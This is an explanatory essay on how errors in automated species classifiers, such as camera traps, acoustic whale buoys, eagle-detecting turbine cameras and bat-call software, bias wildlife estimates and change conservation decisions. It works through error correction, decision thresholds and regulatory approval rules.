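A correction can only account for errors that had a chance of being checked. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), design-based supervised learning stays valid however biased the labels are, but only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Many wildlife teams check only the photos that the classifier labels as the species they study. In the lynx example, checking only those photos would remove all the false detections but give an estimate of 1.8 percent instead of the true 2 percent, because nobody looks for the missed lynx. If the classifier's recall were 50 percent, the estimate would be 1 percent. Idaho's wolf survey has the same problem with the photos it discards as empty.

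Errors that change over time are harder to notice. Liu and colleagues also measured the public's share of speaking time. The software's recall, weighted by speaking time, was 57 percent before the Covid-19 pandemic, 77 percent during it and 64 percent afterwards. The public's uncorrected share fell from 23.9 percent before the pandemic to 15.7 percent during it. Correcting both periods with the study's overall error rates would give a fall from about 30 to 18 percent. Using separate error rates for each period gave a fall from 38.0 to 16.7 percent.

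All three versions show that the public spoke less, but the estimated declines are 8, 12 and 21 percentage points. The estimate for the earlier period is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 26.7 to 52.3 percent. A wildlife agency that checked a sample in one year and reused the error rates for the next five could get the size of a trend wrong in the same way.

Each method is vulnerable to a different change in the sample. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose to check some meetings with a lot of public comment. A correction that uses recall and specificity still works with such a sample, as long as those rates are the same in all meetings. The simple form of prediction-powered inference would have given the wrong answer, because it needs a sample that represents all the meetings.

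Expert labels can also be uncertain, and both general methods normally treat them as true. Liu and colleagues dropped one round of labelling because the assistants agreed too little. They argue that mistakes in the remaining human labels make the software look less accurate than it is. That holds if people and software make unrelated mistakes, but when both make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as correct. The assistants also had instructions to choose "member of the public" when they were unsure, so mistakes in doubtful cases probably lean towards that label, and the correction would carry this bias into the estimate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses uncertain expert labels directly.

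Keeping only the labels that everyone agrees on can make a classifier's error rates look too low. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, used photos from the Serengeti that at least ten volunteers had labelled. They had at least 700 training photos of Grant's gazelle when they accepted labels with 66 percent agreement, but 370 when they required full agreement. A checked sample with the same rule would lose many photos of look-alike species, which classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

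### What checking costs

Checking even a large sample by hand takes little time compared with the time a classifier saves. Cohen and colleagues had an AI model score the body condition of deer in 104,464 photos, which took about 40 minutes and would have taken more than five months by hand. They trained the model on 2,869 photos that people had scored, and the final analysis combined its output with just 92 further human scores. Their statistical model treats the AI's confidences as measurements and estimates how they relate to body condition.

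Checking a modest sample of recordings can also prevent a bad choice of software. In *Methodological choices influence ecological inference in passive acoustic monitoring*, Piatti, de Sousa and colleagues studied a nightjar, a nocturnal bird, at seven sites in and around Brazil's Pantanal wetlands. They checked 1,199 one-minute recordings, about 1 percent of the total. Predicted occupancy on cool nights was over 90 percent with the ready-made BirdNET model, but below 25 percent with a version trained on local recordings. Both models showed less activity on warmer and more humid nights. The researchers needed the checked sample, not just the occupancy models, to find that the cutoffs with the highest precision gave far better calibrated results.

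Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks. Suppose lynx fall from 2 to 1 percent of photos, and experts check 1,000 random photos in each of the two years. With the weaker classifier and the best λ, the decline is only about twice the standard error of the difference, so 2,000 checks are barely enough to detect it. A real survey would need more because errors cluster by camera.

Checking some photos at a higher rate than others can give a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. If the experts check 500 of the photos labelled "lynx" and 500 of the rest, and weight the results to account for the different rates, the standard error for one year falls from 0.39 to 0.23 percentage points. But the 500 photos from the rest contain only about one missed lynx on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. The estimate is then about 1.8 percent, and its standard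 error is too small because it is calculated as if the classifier missed no lynx.

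## When an error changes the decision

A wrong estimate does harm only if it leads someone to a different decision. Agencies often decide by comparing an estimate or score with a decision threshold, the value at which the decision changes. An error matters if it moves the estimate or score across that threshold.

The size of an error can be a poor guide to whether it changes a decision. In the Doñana study, rabbits and hares used 24 percent of the area according to the experts' labels, 17 percent according to the volunteers' and 76 percent according to DeepFaune's. If the park started a recovery programme whenever the figure was below 50 percent, DeepFaune's error would prevent a needed programme, and the volunteers' error would make no difference. With a threshold of 20 percent, the volunteers' 7-point error would start an unnecessary programme, while DeepFaune's 52-point error would change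 nothing.

The probability of a changed decision is the chance that the classifier's labels lead to a different decision than correct labels would have. Suppose a government bans logging in a district if a rare owl uses less than 30 percent of the sites there. The true figure is 25 percent, and a survey with correct labels has a standard error of 3 points. A classifier that adds 4 points to every estimate changes the decision whenever correct labels would have given an estimate between 26 and 30 percent, which happens in about 32 percent of surveys. If the owl used 15 percent of sites, the same error would change the decision in about one survey in 8,000.

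The expected harm of the error is this probability multiplied by the cost of the wrong decision. If wrongly allowing the logging would do $10 million of damage, the expected harm is about $3.2 million in the first case and $1,200 in the second. The government should be willing to pay a lot for expert checks in the first case and almost nothing in the second, although the classifier is equally wrong in both.

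### Weighing false alarms against misses

Some decisions concern a single event, such as whether there is a whale in a shipping lane. Let p be the probability that the event is real, given the evidence. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Doing nothing risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the extra harm from not acting when the event is real. Acting is cheaper if p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), which rearranges to:

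act if p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. Someone who acts on events just above that threshold will be wrong about 50 times for each time they are right. The rule doesn't account for the possibility that people who get so many false alarms may stop responding.

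Medicine has long used this reasoning. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, cite a 1980 article by Pauker and Kassirer on the "threshold approach", in which a doctor acts on both the probability of a disease and the consequences of treating or not treating it.

Any fixed cutoff implies a ratio between how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is, even if nobody chose that ratio. A cutoff of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. A cutoff of 0.9, which many wildlife teams use to get clean data, makes sense for a decision only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Both statements hold only if the score is a true probability, which it often isn't.

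### A software update that hides a decline

Decisions about a species' status usually rest on thousands of labels collected over years. Suppose an agency uses the share of samples a classifier labels as positive as an index of abundance. Between two surveys, the share of samples that actually contain the species falls from 20 to 14 percent, a 30 percent decline. Over the same period, a software update lowers the classifier's specificity from 95 to 90 percent, while its recall stays at 90 percent.

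The index is 22.0 percent in the first survey (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) and 21.2 percent in the second (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.10), so the 30 percent decline appears as a decline of about 4 percent. The table compares this method with other ways of handling the same data.

| Method | First survey (%) | Second survey (%) | Apparent decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20.0 | 14.0 | 30 |
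| Old software for both surveys | 22.0 | 16.9 | 23 |
| Old software, then new | 22.0 | 21.2 | 4 |
| New software for both surveys | 26.0 | 21.2 | 18 |
| Old, then new, corrected with the old error rates | 20.0 | 19.1 | 5 |
| Old, then new, each corrected with its own error rates | 20.0 | 14.0 | 30 |

If someone kept the old recordings or photos, running the new software on them removes most of the problem. But false positives still make the decline look too small.

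The obvious comparison is the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classifies species by extinction risk. Under its criterion A, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30 percent over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, Endangered at 50 percent and Critically Endangered at 80 percent. These thresholds rise to 50, 70 and 90 percent if the causes of a past decline are reversible, understood and no longer operating. Assessors may use an index of abundance as evidence of the decline if it suits the species. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IUCN has not changed the thresholds since 2001, although it has updated the guidelines for applying them 16 times.

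If the index is proportional to the population, the species in the example should be Vulnerable, but an assessor who sees a 4 percent decline would not list it under criterion A. The classifier has in effect raised the threshold for listing. With the old software throughout, the index falls by 30 percent only when the true decline reaches 39 percent. With the update in between, the true decline would have to reach 66 percent, well into the Endangered range.

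A software update can also make a stable species appear to decline. If the species stays at 10 percent of samples while the update raises specificity from 90 to 99 percent, the index drops from 18.0 to 9.9 percent. This 45 percent drop would make the species look Vulnerable.

The Red List has some protection against errors like these. Assessors can enter a range of plausible values for a decline and choose a category according to how much risk they are willing to accept, although they would need to know about the software update to make the range wide enough. They also apply as many of the five criteria as the data allow, and the species gets the highest category that any of them supports. This protects better against a missed decline than a false one, because another criterion, such as a small and shrinking range, may still put the species in the right category if the index misses a decline.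 A false decline under criterion A is enough to list the species, whatever the other criteria show.

A wrong category can have wide consequences. Akçakaya and colleagues describe how governments use Red List data to decide which species to protect by law, and how funders use them to allocate money. They stress that the IUCN never meant the list to be the only basis for setting conservation priorities.

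Software changes distorted a series like this in a test at a California wind farm. IdentiFlight is a camera system that looks for eagles near turbines and logs each bird or other moving object about once per second. In *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023), raptor biologists checked a year of the system's labels. The table gives percentages, calculated from the paper's counts, for five periods with different versions or conditions of the system.

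| Period | Recall | Specificity | Records that were eagles | Records labelled "eagle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2018 | 91 | 85 | 6.5 | 19.9 |
| September–October 2018 | 69 | 96 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| October 2018–February 2019 | 65 | 91 | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| February–April 2019 | 84 | 77 | 9.9 | 29.0 |
| April–June 2019 | 90 | 84 | 2.1 | 17.5 |

In September 2018 the system got a neural network meant to stop it from mistaking ravens for eagles. The share of records labelled "eagle" then fell by more than half, although the share that were actually eagles rose slightly. From the first period to the last, the true share fell by about two-thirds, while the labelled share fell by only an eighth. Nobody used these figures as an index of abundance, and a bird that circles for ten minutes produces far more records than one that flies past. But a monitoring programme that installs updates as they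 arrive could easily produce a similar series, with no correct labels to check it against.

### Whale calls that close fisheries

Slow decisions leave time, at least in principle, to find an error like this, but there is much less time when a single detection triggers action. North Atlantic right whales are endangered, and many die from ship strikes or entanglement in fishing gear. Canada and the United States both respond to individual detections of the whales, including calls picked up by underwater microphones.

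Canada's rules are the stricter of the two. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 Fisheries management measures to protect North Atlantic Right Whales* (2026) says that in the Gulf of St. Lawrence and two other areas, one confirmed right whale, seen or heard, closes the surrounding waters to lobster traps, crab pots and other untended gear for at least 15 days. The closure covers the whale's grid square and up to eight squares around it, an area that Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 fishery management measures* puts at about 2,000 square kilometres. Crews get at least 48 hours to remove their gear. In the Gulf, if a second detection comes between days 9 and 15 and on or after 1 June, the squares stay closed until 15 November. Reopening requires two flights that find no whales, so bad weather can prolong a closure.

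These closures can also affect shipping. Transport Canada (2026) bars most vessels longer than 13 metres from an area near the Shediac Valley, in the Gulf. The restriction starts once the fisheries department has closed 80 percent of the area to fishing for the season, or on 15 June at the latest, which was the start date in 2026. Breaking the rules can lead to a penalty of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars, or a larger fine or prison after a conviction.

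In the United States, a detection usually leads to a request. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency responsible for whales, declares a "Slow Zone" and asks ships to avoid it or travel at 10 knots or less. Microphones triggered 47 of the 77 zones in 2022 and sightings triggered 30, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dynamic Management Areas (DMAs) and Right Whale Slow Zones Declared During 2022* (2023). The agency was still using Slow Zones in November 2026, when it extended one in Cape Cod Bay (*Right Whale slow zone extended in Cape Cod Bay through November 29*, 2026). Separate rules from 2008 make speed limits mandatory in certain places and seasons, but NOAA is now questioning them, as Ferrari (2026) reports in *Speed Limits for Ships Protect Endangered Right Whales From Vessel Strikes*.

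The same false detection can close a fishing ground in Canada but lead only to a request to slow down in the United States. When the label and classifier are the same, the difference in stakes comes entirely from the rule each country applies to a detection.

The best measurements of the error rates come from a buoy off Massachusetts. Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues describe the system in *Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales* (2019). Software on the seafloor traces the pitch of each sound, compares it with a library of whale calls and sends the results ashore every two hours. Once a day, an analyst spends 30 to 45 minutes looking at the traces and marks each 15-minute period as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected" for each species. The results then go to managers and the Coast Guard. A call made just after the morning review may not be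 confirmed for almost a day.

After recovering the buoy, the researchers listened to five months of its recordings and compared them with the analyst's decisions. The analyst raised no false alarms about right whales, but when the whales were audible, the analyst missed them on 7 of 26 days (27 percent) and in 42 percent of the 15-minute periods. The absence of false alarms is encouraging but doesn't prove that they are extremely rare. Over the 110 days without right whales, having none would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7 percent per day. Even a rate of 1 percent per day would probably produce at least one false alarm in 100 days without whales.

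The classifier caused only some of the misses. In two-thirds of the missed periods, the whales called after the buoy had used up its hourly limit of 8 kilobytes of detailed data. The researchers had set the limit to save money on satellite transmission and the analyst's time. A test of the classifier on labelled calls would not have revealed this problem.

The other cause of misses is a deliberate choice. Baumgartner and colleagues told the analyst to mark "detected" only when the evidence was convincing, because stopping construction, slowing ships or moving a fishery is expensive. They write that the opposite choice would be just as defensible and that these are policy decisions. When the analyst marked "possibly detected" for right whales, the recordings confirmed a whale in about 64 of 73 periods (88 percent). By their figures, counting those periods as detections would raise the share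 of whale periods found from about 41 to 71 percent and add about five clearly false detections.

Under the cost rule, ignoring a signal that is right 88 percent of the time makes sense only if a false alarm is more than seven times as bad as a miss. That is hard to argue when the whale is endangered, especially if the response is a voluntary speed limit. The loss may be smaller than it looks, though, because some of these periods probably fell on days that already had a definite detection.

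The same reasoning applies to paying an analyst to check a signal. Suppose a check costs K, takes negligible time and always shows whether the signal is correct. If the signal is correct with probability p, acting on it without a check has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Checking is the cheapest option when K is lower than both. If a check costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, checking is cheapest when p is between 0.2 and 90 percent.

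### Cameras that stop wind turbines

When an eagle flies towards a turbine, there is no time for an analyst to review the images. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines* reports that IdentiFlight photographs a nearby bird about ten times a second and decides by itself whether to stop a turbine. At the California wind farm, the system ordered a stop when it was more than 89 percent confident that the bird was an eagle and the bird was either close to the blades or less than 60 seconds from them. The orders were virtual, so the turbines kept running and Duerr and colleagues could count the orders without affecting the site.

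Over the year, the system correctly labelled 77 percent of eagle records and 85 percent of the others. It issued 850 orders for eagles and 5,439 for other targets, mainly ravens, so only 13.5 percent of the orders were for eagles. An earlier winter study had found ravens more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in southern California's deserts. Anyone who used the 89 percent cutoff as a probability in the cost rule would have been far off.

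The number of false orders also depended on more than the classifier. Its specificity was 85 percent in the first period and 84 percent in the last, but false orders rose from about 33 to 272 per week. Differences in how many other birds were around and how close they flew to the turbines could cause such a rise even if the software stayed the same.

A false order is cheap, however. The average one lasted a little over three minutes and affected one 1.5-megawatt turbine. Even at full power, that turbine would have lost about 0.08 megawatt-hours, worth roughly 4 dollars at an assumed 50 dollars per megawatt-hour. The false orders totaled 301 hours across 21 turbines. Duerr and colleagues point out that frequent stops also wear out the machinery, a cost not included in this estimate.

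Only 13 of the 6,289 orders were for eagles that entered the space swept by the blades. If only those orders were necessary, there were 483 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, and the orders were worth issuing if preventing one entry was worth more than about 2,000 dollars plus the wear from stopping. Not every eagle that enters this space gets hit, so the value of saving an eagle would have to be several times higher. That still seems plausible for a protected species, so the system may have been worth using even though most of its stops were unnecessary, because each one cost little.

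Stopping turbines seems to reduce eagle collisions. Duerr and colleagues cite studies from another North American wind farm where the system reduced them by 82 to 85 percent. Turbines there could stop in as little as 20 seconds, compared with about 60 in California, so a correct label in California might come too late to save the eagle.

### Passing on only the label

The cost rule needs a probability, but many pipelines pass on only the most likely label. Humpherys and Jones call this "hardening" the prediction. In their invented example, an AI model gives probabilities for five causes of a patient's chest pain. A separate table lists, for each cause, the risk that a patient who has it will die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

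| Cause | Model's probability (%) | Risk with this cause (%) | Contribution to the patient's risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or oesophagus | 52 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Muscle or bone | 18 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18 | 15 | 2.70 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4 | 50 | 2.00 |

Multiplying each cause's probability by its risk and adding the results gives a total risk of 5.57 percent. If the model passes on only its top label, the next step looks up the risk for stomach problems and finds 0.1 percent. Stomach problems are the most likely cause, but using their risk alone understates the patient's risk more than fiftyfold. A doctor or insurer who approves a scan when the risk is at least 2 percent would approve it given the full probabilities but refuse it given only the label.

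Baumgartner and colleagues note that humpback song sometimes includes a rising sound similar to the right whale's call. Suppose a classifier gives a sound a 70 percent chance of being a humpback and a 30 percent chance of being a right whale. If it reports only the label "humpback", no one acts. But if missing a right whale is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, action is justified when the chance of a right whale is above about 2 percent, and here it is 15 times that. For this decision, the system would only need to pass on the probability of a right whale.

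Hardening discards the probabilities of the other causes. It also treats every patient labelled as having stomach problems as if the label were correct, when some have a torn aorta. A system that can only pass on labels can still avoid this second mistake by measuring what happened to earlier patients with that label, including those labelled wrongly.

Passing on only the label doesn't change the decision if the label's risk is far enough from the threshold. Humpherys and Jones calculate a sufficient distance by multiplying the probability that the top label is wrong by the largest difference in risk between it and any other class. The risk calculated from all the class probabilities can't differ from the label's risk by more than this amount. In their invented mammogram example, "probably benign" means a 1 percent risk of cancer, the next category means 6 percent, and the threshold is 2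 percent. If the model is 90 percent sure of "probably benign", the largest possible error is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 points, which is too little to reach the threshold. If it is 70 percent sure, the largest possible error is 1.5 points. The risk calculated from all the probabilities is then 2.5 percent, which is above the threshold, so using only the label leads to a different decision.

Developers can also count how often this happens. Humpherys and Jones propose reporting the share of cases in which the label and the full probabilities fall on different sides of the threshold, separately for each direction. This share is the probability that one kind of error changes the decision, and developers can measure it without knowing what eventually happened to the patients.

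Keeping the probabilities doesn't help if they are wrong for the place where people use them. Suppose the mammogram model was developed on a population where 10 percent of cases are in the riskier category, and a clinic uses it where 40 percent are. For the same image, the correct probability of the riskier category rises from 30 to 72 percent, which changes the most likely label and raises the calculated risk from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that a patient's risk depends only on the diagnosis. If it also depends heavily on age, for example, the weighted sum can be further from the truth than a well-chosen label. All the medical figures are hypothetical, so they show only that the loss can be large.

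### What raises or lowers the stakes

Four features of a pipeline strongly affect how much harm an error can do. Someone rating a classifier could look up most of them without testing the software. The table compares these features for the three kinds of decision above.

| | Red List category based on an index | Canadian fishing closure | Turbine stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Thousands of labels over years | One confirmed detection | A few seconds of images |
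| Duration of a false alarm | Until the next assessment | At least 15 days in deep water | About three minutes |
| When people notice a miss | Perhaps years later | Often never | When someone finds a dead eagle |
| Other evidence | Other criteria and expert assessors | Sightings and survey flights | None before the stop |

Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that all the labels share, such as those caused by a change in specificity after an update. When a decision depends on a single detection, nothing cancels a random mistake, but the mistake affects only one closure or one turbine. Presence surveys for bats fall between these cases because a few calls can determine the status of a whole site.

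In the same pipeline, a false alarm is often easier to reverse than a missed detection. A closed fishery can reopen and a stopped turbine can restart, but a dead whale or an extinct species can't be brought back. This is the main reason to set a low threshold for action in such cases, though it is a weaker reason when false alarms also do lasting damage. For instance, a crab crew that loses its season because of a mistaken second detection can't fish that season later.

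An error can keep repeating until someone notices it. People are more likely to notice a false alarm than a missed whale, because they act on the alarm and may look for the whale. If a flight finds nothing, the alarm may still have been correct, because the whale may have left. A missed whale usually leaves no sign of the error, and the Massachusetts buoy's recordings could be checked only when researchers recovered the buoy after a year. An agency that learns about errors only from complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and is likely to raise its cutoff too far.

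Other evidence helps only if its errors are independent of the classifier's. The aerial surveys near the buoy meet this condition. On 13 of the 14 days when aerial observers saw right whales within 40 kilometres, the analyst had also reported them in the previous 48 hours, which suggests that silent whales were not a big problem there. But an agency that bases both its abundance index and its range map on the same classifier's labels has only one source of evidence. If the classifier reports a species where it doesn't live, both will make the species look safer than it is, and an assessor who sees them agree may become more confident in the wrong category.

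## How bat-call software informs endangered-species decisions

In the eastern United States, software that identifies bat calls can help determine whether a developer may clear woodland without special measures to protect endangered bats. One public agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, writes the survey rules, approves the software and decides what each result means, so outsiders can follow an error through every step of the process.

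The US Endangered Species Act protects the Indiana bat and the northern long-eared bat, and in 2022 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed protecting the tricolored bat too. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, has killed millions of bats and made these species so scarce that surveyors seldom catch them in nets. Surveyors now rely more on ultrasonic microphones, which record the calls bats use to navigate and hunt.

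### From a project plan to "probable absence"

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat & Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) set out the procedure. Surveys are voluntary, because a developer can instead assume the bats are present and agree on measures to protect them.

The developer first enters the project's location in an online tool that shows whether it lies within a species' range. The agency's local office then looks for records of the species. If someone has found an Indiana bat within 2.5 miles, or one of the other two species within 1.5 miles, the agency normally treats that species as present and accepts no new survey.

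The next step is a habitat check. For the northern long-eared bat, suitable habitat is woodland with trees at least 3 inches thick that have loose bark, cracks or cavities. A project without suitable habitat needs no survey.

Otherwise, the developer can commission a survey with nets, microphones or both. The survey season runs from 15 May to 15 August in most of the range. For every 123 acres of affected habitat, an acoustic survey takes at least 10 detector-nights for the Indiana bat and 14 for the other two species. A detector-night is one microphone recording from sunset to sunrise. The agency chose these numbers so that, when bats are present, a survey would miss them no more than about 10 percent of the time. Surveyors must repeat nights that were too cold, wet or windy.

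Surveyors then run all the recordings through an approved program, which they have to name in advance and can't switch later. The program labels each recording and calculates a p-value for each species on each night.

| Software result | What follows |
|---|---|
| No recording labelled as a listed species | Probable absence, with no human check |
| At least one such label, p-value of 0.05 or less | The developer accepts presence or has an expert check |
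| At least one such label, p-value above 0.05 | The developer assumes presence or has an expert check |

An expert who can't confirm any of the labelled recordings must also review the night's other high-pitched calls, including those the program couldn't identify. If the expert still finds no listed bat, the agency recommends no further summer surveys, and the negative result normally stands for at least five years.

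### A test that starts from absence

The p-value comes from a statistical test that allows for common bats mislabelled as rare ones. Wildlife Acoustics, which makes the program Kaleidoscope Pro, quotes the agency as requiring the test because identifications are never perfect and a single recording is therefore too little to rely on.

The test compares how well the night's labels fit two explanations, one with the listed bat and one without it. Suppose a program labels 5 percent of little brown bat recordings "Indiana bat". On a night with 100 little brown recordings and no Indiana bats, it will give about five false labels. Ten or more false labels would occur on only 3 percent of such nights, so ten labels count as evidence that the bat is present. Nine or more would occur on 6 percent, so nine labels don't. If an Indiana bat adds three correct labels to the five false ones, the total is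 eight and the test doesn't detect the bat. With 20 little brown recordings, four labels would be enough.

A high p-value shows only that the software could have produced the same labels with no such bat present, but the agency used to treat the bat as absent when it got one. Under the earlier rules, a developer needed no further surveys if the p-value was above 0.05, according to *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species* (Solick, Hopp and colleagues, 2024).

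Hopp, Solick and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species*, measured how many recordings the test needs. They assembled 5,625 artificial nights for each of two programs, Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat, using only recordings that the program had identified correctly, so any failure came from the test, not the labels. Both programs needed 8 to 10 recordings of an Indiana bat or northern long-eared bat in one night to detect it reliably. Real surveys require more because the programs also mislabel calls. Kaleidoscope Pro correctly labels only 19 percent of Indiana bat recordings, so it would need about 42 recordings to get eight correct labels.

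Few places produce that many. At Fort Drum, an army base in New York, detectors recorded an average of about 73 bat files a night after white-nose syndrome arrived, and Indiana bats made up about 1 percent of the calls. Hopp and colleagues also cite a study of 50 planned wind-energy sites, none of which averaged more than 15 bat passes per detector-night across all species.

*Second Guessing the Maximum Likelihood Estimator Values for Bat Surveys* covers 4,873 nights of detector data. On nights when a program labelled at least one recording as a listed bat but the p-value was too high to indicate that the species was present, the program had usually given fewer than 15 recordings that label.

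The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's own software testing led it to the same number. A footnote in its *Automated Acoustic Bat ID Software Programs* (2026) warns that the test is unreliable for rare species with fewer than 15 files a night, and tells surveyors to ignore the p-value and either assume the species is present or have an expert check the files. The agency's *Range-wide Indiana Bat & Northern Long-eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2024) had required such checks only in certain surveys for the tricolored bat. Now one label establishes presence unless an expert rejects it.

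The new rule doesn't help when the program labels no calls as an Indiana bat's. At a recall of 19 percent, the program has a 35 percent chance of missing all five calls from an Indiana bat recorded five times. If it also gives no false Indiana bat labels, nobody listens to that survey's recordings. Mislabelling a common bat as an Indiana bat can therefore help protect a real one, because the false label makes an expert review the rest of the night's recordings.

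Statistical models that correct for false detections work well for large surveys but help little at a single small site. In *Statistical assessment on determining local presence of rare bat species*, Irvine and colleagues (2022) found through simulations that simple occupancy models gave estimates too biased to determine whether a rare bat was present locally, even with false positives removed.

### What a program must do to win approval

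The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tests bat-call software with the U.S. Geological Survey, a government science agency. Its *Testing Procedures, Performance Criteria and Approval Process for Automated Acoustic Bat ID* (2019) describes the method for the Indiana bat and northern long-eared bat. Testers keep a library of more than 2,500 recordings of bats of known species and of noise such as rain and insects. They draw ten random sets from it and run the program on each set three times: once with all species, once without Indiana bats and once without northern long-eared bats.

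To be approved for a species, the program must report it in all 20 runs that contain it and wrongly report it in no more than two of the ten runs that don't. The agency judges the nightly finding of presence or absence because that is the result it uses, and treats the accuracy of individual labels as supplementary information.

The agency is stricter about misses than about false positives because misses can lead to "take", the Act's term for harming or killing a protected animal. It still limits false positives because they unnecessarily restrict public and private activities. The field survey may already miss up to 10 percent of Indiana bats, so the agency allows the software no misses in the test.

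A program can pass all 20 runs and still miss the bat on some nights. If the runs were independent, a program that misses the bat on 5 percent of nights would pass all 20 about a third of the time. The limit on false positives is even looser. A program that wrongly reports the species on 30 percent of nights would meet it 38 percent of the time.

Even a much lower rate adds up over a survey. If each detector-night without the bat has a 5 percent chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one in 14 such nights is 51 percent. False findings should be rarer at many real sites than in the library tests, which are deliberately hard. They mix similar species that may never live in the same place. The tests are easier in other ways because, as the agency acknowledges, the library probably lacks some of the calls that each species makes in the wild.

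The 20 March 2026 list includes three programs approved for all three species. Full-spectrum recordings keep the detail of the sound, while zero-crossing recordings keep a simplified trace of its pitch.

| Program | Approved version | Recording format |
|---|---|---|
| Bat Call Identification (BCID) | 2.8 | Zero-crossing |
| Kaleidoscope Pro | 5.7.0 | Both |
| SonoBat | 30.1 and 30.2 | Full-spectrum |

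A fourth program, EchoClass, is a "candidate" that surveyors may use only alongside an approved program. No program is approved for areas where similar-sounding western species also occur.

Approval covers specific settings and a specific classifier. New versions of Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat can be released without another test only if the classifier stays the same. This helps prevent an unnoticed update from hiding a population decline, as long as surveyors check what they have installed. SonoBat now offers classifiers dated May 2026 for the Northeast and Midwest, which are newer than those on the March list. In a notice about the 2026 guidelines, Kuczynska and Utrup (2026) remind surveyors to read the list and all its footnotes before they submit a survey plan.

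### How often the programs are wrong

Solick and colleagues tested slightly older versions of the three programs on 1,120 recordings of nine species and 380 recordings of noise. People had identified each bat in the hand or by spotlight. The table gives recall, then precision, in percent. *Myotis* is the genus that includes the Indiana bat, the northern long-eared bat and the little brown bat.

| Recordings | BCID | Kaleidoscope Pro | SonoBat |
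|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana bat | 9 / 6 | 19 / 5 | 41 / 27 |
| Northern long-eared bat | 1 / 9 | 52 / 46 | 38 / 74 |
| Tricolored bat | 68 / 98 | 91 / 92 | 97 / 98 |
| Any *Myotis* species | 34 / 95 | 97 / 92 | 78 / 99 |

Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat recognise the tricolored bat and the *Myotis* group well, but no program reliably identifies the two endangered species. The test used clean recordings of single bats, so Solick and colleagues expect worse results in ordinary surveys. Precision was low partly because the test contained few recordings of the two endangered species.

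The result for BCID is harder to excuse. It recognised only 1% of northern long-eared bat recordings, and Solick and colleagues asked the agency to reconsider its approval, but BCID was still on the list in March 2026. BCID accepts only zero-crossing files, and the researchers had converted theirs from full-spectrum, which put it at a disadvantage. It may do much better on files from older detectors that record in zero-crossing format. But most detectors on sale now record full-spectrum, so many real surveys would need the same conversion.

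Before anyone had tested the programs this way, researchers compared them with each other. In the best-known comparison, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2019), Nocera, Ford and colleagues ran earlier versions of Kaleidoscope Pro, BCID and EchoClass on summer recordings made at 289 sites at Fort Drum between 2003 and 2017. A trained biologist identified the calls from the earlier years by eye. Agreement between programs on single files was low, at 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The programs agreed 40 to 90 percent of the time on whether a species was present at a site on a given night.

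Nocera and colleagues didn't know which bat had made each call, so they couldn't say which program was right. But disagreement between programs limits how accurate they can be. They cite an earlier study in which four programs agreed on only about 40 percent of files. If two programs disagree on 60 percent of files, at most one is right about each of those files, so their average accuracy can't be above 70 percent.

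Nocera and colleagues found that the programs largely agreed on how bat activity relates to the environment, much as camera-trap classifiers can recover a species' habitat preference while getting occupancy wrong. This is reassuring for habitat research, but a developer needs to know whether endangered bats are present at one site. The rule that surveyors must name their program in advance matters because a developer could otherwise run several programs and report the one that detected no bats.

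### How a red bat becomes an endangered one

A bat's call depends on its surroundings as well as its species. Near branches, the common eastern red bat makes steeper calls, which resemble those of *Myotis* bats.

Roby and Jordan (2024), in *Importance of Manually Vetting Acoustic Bat Call Files*, measured the effect in eastern North Carolina. They chose an area outside the known range of the northern long-eared bat, where a related species, the southeastern myotis, is common. They surveyed 12 sites with nets and microphones and caught 94 bats, none of them northern long-eared. An agency-approved version of Kaleidoscope Pro labelled 201 recordings as northern long-eared bats, including some from every site, and the statistical test indicated that the species was present at three.

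Roby and Jordan then checked all 201 recordings by eye and rejected every one. They attributed 136 to eastern red bats and 47 to southeastern myotis, while the other 18 were too poor to identify. A developer who relied on the software would have had a false finding of presence at 3 of the 12 sites under the older rules and at all 12 under the 2026 rules, because one label is now enough. By ignoring the p-value, the agency has reduced the risk of missing a rare bat but made expert checks much more important.

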